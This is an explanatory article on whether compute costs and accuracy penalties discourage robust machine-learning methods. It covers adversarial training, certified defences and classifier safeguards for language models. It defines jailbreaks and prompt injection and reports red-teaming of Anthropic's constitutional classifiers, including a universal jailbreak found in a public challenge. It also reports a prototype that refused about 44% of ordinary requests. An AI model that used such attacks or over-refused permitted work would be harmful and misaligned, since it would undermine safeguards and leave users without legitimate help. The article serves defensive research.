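# Do compute costs and leaderboard incentives discourage robust machine learning methods?

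## What are robust methods, and what does it mean to say they are neglected?

Robust machine learning tries to keep a model correct when someone tampers with its inputs, when noise corrupts them, or when they stop resembling the data the model learned from. Interest in it grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change invisible to a person could make an accurate image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) give the wrong answer. Researchers have since proposed many remedies, but the few existing interview studies suggest that most companies do not use them. One explanation is that the remedies take more computing power and lower a model's score on the tests developers use to compare models. Some people also ask whether the companies that sell computing hardware are partly responsible.

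### Average loss and worst-case loss

A machine learning model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, written θ. Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model's answer for an input x is far from the correct label y. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make this loss small on average over the data distribution D:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

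In practice, developers average the loss over a finite training set, then test the model on inputs it has not seen. The share it gets right is its standard accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) notes that this measure is often used to compare and benchmark models. Neither average loss nor standard accuracy measures whether a model that is right about a photograph is also right about near copies of it.

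Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built that requirement into the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each example, an imagined attacker picks the change δ from a permitted set S that raises the model's loss the most. Training then adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. S usually limits the size of the change. Under the most common limit, no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε, called the perturbation budget. If the loss is small for the worst change in S, it is small for every change in S, but this guarantee does not cover changes outside S.

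A well-known illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly, and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives the direction in which each pixel value must move for the loss to rise. Then they moved every value by the same small amount in its own bad direction:

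$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here ε is 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looks unchanged, but GoogLeNet now labels it "gibbon", according to the caption of the reproduction in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered in this way to make a model err.

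Tiny changes to the inputs can be enough to fool a network because their effects add up. Suppose one unit of the network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of typical size m and adds up the results. Raising every input with a positive weight by ε, and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε, increases the sum by εmn. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 0.007 the sum increases by roughly 1,050 times the size of a typical weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model can do well on noisy pictures and still fail against an attacker.

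Goodfellow and colleagues needed access to the model's internals to compute that gradient. Not every attacker has this access, so a threat model sets out what the defender assumes an attacker knows and can change. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Black-box attackers are still dangerous, because an adversarial example built against one model often fools another, but they are weaker. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the best model that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 46% of images correctly against their strongest white-box attacks and about 64% against black-box ones.

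Both of those numbers are robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still gets right under a stated attack, and neither means much without its threat model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, fixed the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. It assumed a fully white-box attacker and described robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

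### Four families of method

Adversarial training implements the robust objective almost directly. For each batch of training pictures, an attack algorithm searches for a damaging change, and the training algorithm then updates the weights on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The usual search, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere inside the budget, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back inside the budget if the step has left it, and repeats. Each repetition requires another pass through the network, which adds the extra compute. Even the one-step version that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits cut the model's error under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked good on publication.

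Certified defences try to end this cycle by proving that no change within a stated size can alter a given prediction. Early methods analysed the network itself and could not cope with networks big enough for ImageNet. Randomised smoothing avoids the analysis: it adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection the vote gives. Let the noise have standard deviation σ, let the leading class win a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and let every other class win with probability at most p_B. Then no change shorter than

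$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can overturn the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the length of a change is the square root of its summed squares. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. For scale, a change of length 1 could move a single pixel across its whole range, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. The program can only estimate the probabilities by classifying many noisy copies, so this method adds compute to every prediction. Certificates and attacks also err in opposite directions: a certificate gives a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, an attack an upper bound.

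Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use, needs no attacker at all. One response is to train for the worst-off group of examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here the maximum is over groups g, each with its own distribution P_g, and the average is taken within each group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this objective on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Of 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary model reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group, presumably because it relied on the background. Changing the objective did not always help, because a large network can fit every training picture,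 which already brings its worst-group training loss near zero. On a second dataset, of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with the new objective alone and 86.7% after Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights. The method also requires a group label on every training example, which adds data-preparation work that compute figures don't include.

Language models brought a fourth family, and a less orderly one. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, so that the model leaks information or takes an action its user never asked for. One can still write down a worst case. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the adversarial robustness of a model f as

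$$1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathrm{Risk}(a, f)$$

that is, one minus the highest risk over the set 𝔄 of admissible attacks. The trouble is that nobody has a good way to draw the boundary of 𝔄. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that any text at all might be an attack, that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that people still find better attacks by hand than search algorithms do. They sort existing defences into training on known attacks, training against disturbances to the model's internal representations, separate classifiers that screen inputs or outputs, and random alteration of the prompt. None of these yields security that anyone can formally quantify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise asks for adversarial training on a larger scale and for new algorithms.

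### What the claim about cost asserts

The idea that robust methods lose out on price bundles several statements together, and some could be true while others are false:

- Robust methods need more compute than the ordinary methods they replace. The compute multiplier, the compute of the robust method divided by that of the ordinary one, measures this.
- Robust models score lower on standard benchmarks. The accuracy penalty measures this: the standard accuracy of an ordinary model minus that of its robust counterpart. On a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by benchmark score, a robust model with a penalty would sit below its ordinary twin.
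- These two costs, and not something else, explain why developers make little use of robust methods.
- The revenue of hardware vendors contributes to the low use.

Experiments on models can settle the statements about compute and benchmark scores, and there are early signs in favour of both. Meyers considers retraining on attacked inputs infeasible for models that are already expensive to train, but also reports in the same thesis that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness with no loss of accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no model had yet resisted adversarial examples while keeping the best accuracy on clean inputs. The causal statement instead needs evidence that developers knew of a robust method, considered it, and rejected it because of its cost. As for the vendors, someone would have to show how their revenue affects a developer's choice of training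 method. An obvious difficulty is that a company that sells compute ought to profit from methods that use more of it.

### Neglect in research, neglect in use

Robustness is not neglected as a research topic. Croce and colleagues cited a count of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples alone, and NIST reported over 11,354 preprints on the broader topic of attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, rates the field as not very neglected and describes its progress as modest.

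Deployment looks quite different. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers who build models for companies, and only one had put any defence against such attacks in place. They recruited through a freelancing platform and did not claim a representative sample, so the result is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size. The study also predates much of the present use of language models, whose developers do spend effort on safeguards. Rando and colleagues say companies increasingly rely on complex defence systems. Any neglect probably varies a good deal between the four families.

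Low use of robust methods also does not prove that they are neglected. Several of the people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed forecast sales from a company's own records. Few outsiders can feed such a model a doctored input, so having no defence may be the right decision. A face-recognition system that guards payments has a stronger need for one, and attackers have got past such a system at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. It is therefore more useful to call a robust method neglected when it would prevent more expected loss than it costs and the developer still does not use it. Whether a case meets this definition can depend on whose losses are counted, because a developer who bears only part of the damage from a failure can lose nothing by leaving out a robust method even when people as a whole are worse off.

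### Rival explanations

At least four explanations other than cost could account for the neglect of robust methods. They can operate together, but they predict different responses to a drop in cost. If compute and lost accuracy are the obstacles, developers should quickly adopt a robust method that needs less compute and loses less accuracy. That method would make no difference to developers who have never heard of the problem, which is common. Nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues spoke to did not know of adversarial machine learning.

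Others know about the attacks but think they are unlikely. They may be right, as with the sales forecasts, or they may have the wrong threat model. One interviewee, whose company offered its models through a public interface, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers before using adversarial examples, but a black-box attacker could use them through the public interface without breaking in.

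A developer may also prefer cheaper protection, such as restricting who can query the model or leaving the matter to the security team. This can be sensible where it keeps attackers away from the model, but it fails when the attacker is a paying customer who is allowed to submit inputs. One interviewee at a bank had overlooked this case.

Another possible explanation is that robust methods do not work well enough to be worth using, whatever they cost. Rando and colleagues judge even the simplified problem of small, bounded changes to images largely unsolved after a decade of work. NIST describes many mitigations as empirical and limited, and warns that new attacks may defeat them. According to the FAR.AI essay, attackers have either broken a defence or not yet tried hard to break it. Some researchers point out that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues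 accept that this may be true for typical attacks but see barely any improvement in the worst case, which is the focus of the robust objective. Poor effectiveness is the hardest explanation to separate from cost, because a developer who rejects a robust method as too expensive may mean that it protects too little for the money.

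## How much more compute do robust methods need?

Estimates of the compute needed to train a robust model range from about the same as for an ordinary model to more than a thousand times as much. They differ mostly because people count different things.

### Counting the passes in adversarial training

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. In each step, the program runs a batch of examples forward through the network to compute the loss, works backward through the network to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights. One forward pass and one backward pass together take an amount of compute c.

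Adversarial training by projected gradient descent runs an attack before each update. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, write the attack as a loop that repeats this line K times:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big)$$

Here η is the step size, and clipping keeps every pixel change within the budget ε. Each repetition needs its own forward and backward pass, because the gradient changes as soon as the picture does. The weight update then needs one more pair of passes, so the compute multiplier is

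$$\frac{Kc + c}{c} = K + 1$$

Mądry and colleagues used 7 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on handwritten digits, which gives multipliers of 8 and 41.

Measured times fit the formula well. On a single graphics card, Wong and colleagues measured 104.9 seconds per epoch (one run through the CIFAR-10 training set) for seven-step training. A method that makes only one forward and one backward pass per picture, as ordinary training does, took 13.1 seconds, so seven-step training took 8.0 times as long. One-step training took 25.4 seconds, 1.9 times as long as that method; the formula gives 2.

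A finer count gives a somewhat lower multiplier. A backward pass normally takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, but an attack only needs the gradient with respect to the picture, which takes about half as much as the full backward pass. In units of one forward pass, an ordinary training step takes 3 and an attack step takes 2, so training with K attack steps takes (2K + 3)/3 times as much compute as ordinary training, or 5.7 times for seven steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted 27 units for their ten-step method, nine times an ordinary step. Their figure includes extra passes for TRADES, a loss that balances performance on clean and attacked pictures.

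Other robust methods need less compute. *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that training against noise, blur and similar corruptions can triple the compute needed, because one leading method passes three versions of every picture through the network. The worst-group objective that Sagawa and colleagues tested needs no extra passes, since it only changes how much each example's loss counts.

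### Cheaper attacks

One way to save compute is to use every backward pass twice. In 2019 Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, in which a single backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the picture, and the program updates both at once. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, so that the attack can strengthen over several updates, and makes correspondingly fewer runs through the dataset. Each pass takes about as much compute as in ordinary training. Training still took about 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet.

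Wong and colleagues tried training with the one-step attack from the panda example, which researchers had long dismissed as too weak for the purpose. When the attack started from the unaltered picture, the trained model had 0% robust accuracy against projected gradient descent. Starting from a random point inside the budget raised this to 44%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46%, about the same as Mądry and colleagues had reported for seven-step training. The tests used a much stronger attack than the training did, with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

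They also borrowed two tricks from competitions to train ordinary models quickly. One raises and then lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and the other does much of the arithmetic at lower precision. With everything combined, they reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for free training. On ImageNet, at a budget of 2/255, they reached 43% in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training.

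| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| Seven-step, with speed tricks | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, with speed tricks | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| One-step, with speed tricks | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Using fewer attack steps accounts for only a small part of the speedup in the table. Seven-step training became 284 times faster with the same number of attack steps, partly because the original code trained a different network. Going from seven steps to one then made training a further 2.8 times faster. The speed tricks also work for ordinary training, so they reduce the compute a robust model needs but have little effect on the compute multiplier. More attack steps still gave some extra protection. Seven-step training reached 50.7% robust accuracy when it ran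 for 69 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

One-step training can also fail partway through a run, with robust accuracy on the training data suddenly falling to zero. In this failure, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist only the one-step attack. When they set the step size to twice the budget, the finished model had 86% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so a developer who checked only standard accuracy would have missed the failure. To catch it, they run a stronger attack on a small batch from time to time and stop training when robust accuracy drops. In that example, stopping early gave 40% robust accuracy but lowered standard accuracy to 71%.

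Hua and colleagues regard the weakness as more serious. They cite later work in which one-step methods failed against stronger attackers, and other work in which one-step attacks hurt newer training methods such as TRADES. Their own method keeps the multi-step attack but gives the most steps to examples the network only narrowly classifies correctly, and the fewest to examples it misclassifies. A trial on handwritten digits supports this choice. Robust accuracy stayed below 40% when the narrowly correct examples got no attack steps, but rose about a point above the usual 90.6% when the misclassified examples got none. On CIFAR-10, the method made adversarial training 2.2 times faster with no loss of standard or robust accuracy.

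### Why published multipliers disagree

The highest estimate comes from *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025), which argues that most companies should not build robust models. Raff and colleagues write that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much compute. They cite Mądry and colleagues but show no calculation.

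| Source | Multiplier | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | about 1 | Total time for a fast robust run and a fast ordinary run |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | One epoch of one-step training and one ordinary epoch |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 9 | One ten-step training step and one ordinary step, same network |
| Hua and colleagues | up to 10 | Forward and backward passes needed to finish training |
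| Raff and colleagues | 100 to over 1,000 | Not stated |

The lower figures are compatible with each other, because a multiplier of 2 per epoch can shrink to about 1 for a whole run if the robust model needs few epochs and the developer accepts 45% robust accuracy. The multipliers of 9 and 10 apply to the stronger attacks that most researchers use.

The attack that Mądry and colleagues used does not explain the figure from Raff and colleagues, since a multiplier of 100 would need 99 attack steps. Comparing the original seven-step code, which took 4,966 minutes, with a fast run that took 6 would give a number in that range. The ratio is about 800, but most of it comes from improvements in training techniques between the two.

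A record-setting robust model can take thousands of times as much compute to train as a good ordinary one. WideResNet-28-10, a common network for CIFAR-10, needs 10.5 billion arithmetic operations for a forward pass, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Ordinary training for 200 epochs on 50,000 pictures would therefore take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The best robust model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained took more than 10²¹, over 3,000 times as many. Most of that increase comes from a larger network and hundreds of millions of extra training pictures, while the attack accounts for only a factor of nine.

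So a developer who keeps the same network and data should expect adversarial training to take 2 to 10 times as much compute as standard training. The multipliers in the thousands apply to matching the highest robust accuracy reached so far.

### Paying for every prediction

Adversarial training doesn't change the network's size, so it adds compute during training but not at prediction. Randomised smoothing trains the network on noisy pictures, which adds almost no compute. Nearly all of its extra compute is used at prediction, when the network classifies noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote.

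The certificate determines how large the sample of n copies must be, because the sample has to pin down p_A, the leading class's chance of winning a noisy copy. Take the most favourable case, in which all n copies receive the same class. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. A developer who accepts a risk α of issuing a false certificate can therefore claim at most p_A = α^(1/n). With p_B set to 1 − p_A, the formula for R, the certified radius, becomes

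$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

For α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001, with 100 copies to pick the leading class and 100,000 more to bound its probability. Each certified prediction therefore took about 100,000 times as much compute as an ordinary prediction.

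A developer who wants the vote without a certificate needs far fewer copies. If 75 copies out of 100 choose the same class, the result is five standard errors away from an even split. Many copies can run in parallel, which keeps the delay short but doesn't reduce the total compute. Even so, if the model serves many users, multiplying the compute for every prediction by 100 soon adds more compute than multiplying the training compute by eight.

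### What extra compute buys

If robust accuracy rose steadily with compute, a developer could simply buy as much of it as the application needed. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this by training 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than 10,000 hours of graphics-card time. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and gave some of the networks a million extra synthetic pictures. To measure robust accuracy they used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They then took the best network at each level of compute and fitted a curve:

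$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent this small, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would take a model from 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute.

The curve is unreliable for predicting the results of training recipes other than those it was based on. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.1%, when the published record was already 71%. Extrapolating the curve implies that closing this gap would need more than ten million times the compute, but other groups had already closed it by using better synthetic images, and many more of them. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that returns on compute were better with extra data. They could not reproduce one earlier result, getting 59.9% instead of the reported 63.6% with the same settings.

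Bartoldson and colleagues made data part of the formula. In more than 200 training runs, they varied the network from 6 million to 316 million weights and the dataset from 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of several levels of quality. For perfect synthetic pictures, their fitted loss on attacked data is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. More compute can shrink the first two terms but not the third. Halving both of the first two terms takes about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many pictures, and since compute grows with the product of the two, that comes to roughly 370 times the compute. The constant 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, so their formula predicts that no amount of compute will get past that level.

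They used the formula to choose a better balance of network size and data, and reached 73.7%, about three points above the earlier record. Getting close to the 90% ceiling would take around 10³⁰ operations, or, by their estimate, 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

Part of the ceiling comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong, and they often could not name the original object either. In some cases the attack had made a recognisable horse look like a dog. If people classified all the other pictures correctly, their average score would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the gap to perfect robustness cannot be closed under this threat model. After the team removed the pictures they judged invalid, their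 model scored 79.5%.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a later study of larger vision models, reports that the average attack success rate falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But that average covers random perturbations, masks laid over the picture, and standard sets of corrupted or redrawn images. None of these involves searching for the image change most likely to fool a particular model, so the trend is better evidence of robustness to corruption and distribution shift than to a determined attacker.

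### Adversarial training for language models

The added compute is very different when adversarial training is a short stage at the end of a long process. Developers first pretrain language models on an enormous body of text, then adapt them with much less data. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models, and released their data with *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), Canale used these data to work out how much compute each model needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10%.

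The models had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion weights, and their main task was to detect spam. In each round, the program attacked 200 training examples by searching for text that makes the classifier err, then trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. All 16 runs reached the target. Reaching it took about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest, including the attacks. The multiplier on total compute is therefore between 1.0003 and 1.003. This is far lower than 8 because the program attacks a few thousand examples instead of every example the model learns from.

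These figures cover small classifiers and a single family of attacks. Smaller models also trained for more rounds, which may exaggerate their relative compute needs. When the training used a weaker attack that inserts random text, no model reached the target against the stronger attack, which still succeeded 15% to 35% of the time in the best results. Canale also notes that Howe and colleagues found that attacks improve faster than adversarial training as both sides use more compute. A chatbot that must refuse many kinds of harmful request, in any wording, is harder to make robust than a spam filter.

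### Extra reasoning

Many newer language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer, which uses more compute at prediction time. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* cites 2025 work suggesting that this extra compute reliably improves robustness, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) also treats it as a way to gain robustness.

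The extra compute this trade requires depends on the length of the reasoning. A model that writes 3,000 words of reasoning before a 300-word answer generates 11 times as much text as one that answers directly, whether the user is honest or an attacker. Developers often want the reasoning anyway because it improves the answers. In that case, only the reasoning added for safety counts as compute used for robustness.

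### Classifiers that guard a language model

A separate classifier can block harmful exchanges without changing the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

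The prototype's classifiers were built from the same model they guarded. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, no participant found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute, with smaller classifiers and more examples of harmless requests. On automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested. The participants who attacked the prototype had not attacked this version, so the strongest evidence of protection comes from a system that needed more compute. Anthropic later ran a public challenge in which someone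 found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues redesigned the system in three stages (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the prompt and the answer together, which makes coded language easier to catch but takes more compute. Next they put a smaller classifier in front, so that the larger one processed only about 10% of traffic. Finally they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple weighted sum of values that the main model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion weights, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

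| System | Compute relative to the earlier design | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The compute column compares the safeguards with each other, so the 3.5% is not a share of the compute used to run Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that share as roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This is reasonably consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

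Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the version of the earlier design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

The evidence on protection is promising but limited. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and five in 569,000 on the version with a small classifier in front. If the two were equally strong, attackers would find at most one vulnerability in the final system about half the time. Nobody in the final round found a universal jailbreak, although experts working outside the bounty programme had found some for the previous version. All these systems guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the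 1% of extra compute does not protect against every kind of misuse.

### Are the costs falling?

The compute needed to reach a given level of robustness has fallen substantially. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training compute. With the same training compute as the old record, they beat it using a network less than a third of the size. The smaller network also needs less compute for each prediction.

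The compute multiplier has not always fallen. For image classifiers, one-step training reduced it to 2 in 2020, but the record-setting models of 2024 still used ten-step attacks, with a multiplier of 9. Training the most robust image classifier still took about the same multiple of standard compute per step as before, and it also used a much larger dataset. For classifiers that guard language models, the multiplier fell from 1.24 to about 1.01 in a year. A developer who rejected these classifiers in early 2025 because of the extra compute would have little reason to do so now.

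## How much standard accuracy do robust methods give up?

Even with unlimited compute, a developer may lose some standard accuracy by using a robust method. The loss ranges from nothing to well over ten percentage points, depending on the task, the strength of the attack, and the ordinary model used for comparison.

### Why an accurate classifier can be fragile

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which no method can avoid the penalty. Each input belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

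$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η = 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. The sign of a single weak feature gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value of ±0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature alone gives 95% accuracy, so a model that maximises standard accuracy will depend mostly on the weak ones.

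An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature towards the wrong class, turning an average of +0.03 into −0.03. The classifier that uses the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is still right 95% of the time. In this task, the robust classifier's standard accuracy is about five points lower than the averaging classifier's, and its robust accuracy is about 95 points higher.

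A more sophisticated classifier would have the same problem. Suppose one is wrong on only 1% of ordinary inputs. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the reliable feature points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one, so the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of these. It must therefore follow the weak features at least four-fifths of the time when the two kinds of feature disagree. The attack creates the same disagreement in the 95% of inputs whose reliable feature is correct, but now the weak features are wrong. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those inputs right, which is 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5%, the attack leaves every feature pointing to the wrong class.

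In this task, a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. The limit is 76% for a classifier with 96% standard accuracy and 95% for one with 95% standard accuracy. More training data does not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

Researchers have found parts of the same pattern in real data, which is messier. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier trained on handwritten digits gave weight even to pixels that hardly predict the answer, while a robust one gave them none. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On its fitted curve, the change an attacker needs to make is about two-thirds smaller at 80% standard accuracy than at 60%. The effect can reverse when there are very few training examples. In that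 case, adversarial training raised standard accuracy on digits, probably because it kept the model from relying on patterns that occurred by chance in the small sample.

### Measured penalties

Models lose more standard accuracy when they train against larger attacks. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained three versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, apparently on CIFAR-10. The ordinary version reached 95.25% standard accuracy. The version trained against changes of length 0.25 reached 92.77%, and the version trained against changes of length 1 reached 81.62%.

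Sanyal and colleagues traced part of the lost accuracy to unusual examples. Ordinary training memorises odd pictures, such as a rare kind of cat, which helps when the test set contains a similar cat. Robust training tends not to memorise them, because it can't distinguish a rare cat from a mislabelled dog. In one experiment, the researchers assigned random labels to 15% of a set of digits. An ordinary network learned every label, while a robust network got 997 training pictures wrong, 994 of which had random labels. Ignoring wrong labels is useful, but ignoring rare examples lowers accuracy on similar inputs, and an average accuracy figure can hide how much of the drop comes from them.

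Training against a weak enough attack may not lower standard accuracy. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), a ResNet-50 for 100 ImageNet categories had 79.00% standard accuracy after ordinary training and 79.28% after training with an attack budget of 0.25. Its robust accuracy at that budget rose from 46% to 74%. With a budget of 3, standard accuracy fell to 69.88%. The effect also depends on the network's design. *RobustART* (2021) reports that very mild adversarial training raises the standard accuracy of vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, but lowers that of convolutional networks, which scan it with small filters.

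A small loss of standard accuracy can also mean that a model has gained little protection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) adversarially trained an ImageNet classifier, and its standard accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 78.4% to 77.6%. Its accuracy was 74% against a one-step attack of the kind used in training, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, compared with 30% for the ordinary model. A multi-step attack with the same budget cut the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 1.5%.

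Robust training also lowers the standard accuracy of text classifiers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who can replace every word of a film review with a similar one. A typical review then has about 10³¹ possible versions, too many to test one by one. The paper's training method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take over all the versions, and minimises the resulting upper limit on the loss. This method reduced standard accuracy from 89% to 81% and raised accuracy under attack from 8% to 75%. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it reduced standard accuracy from 83% to 79% and raised accuracy under attack from 41% to 75%.

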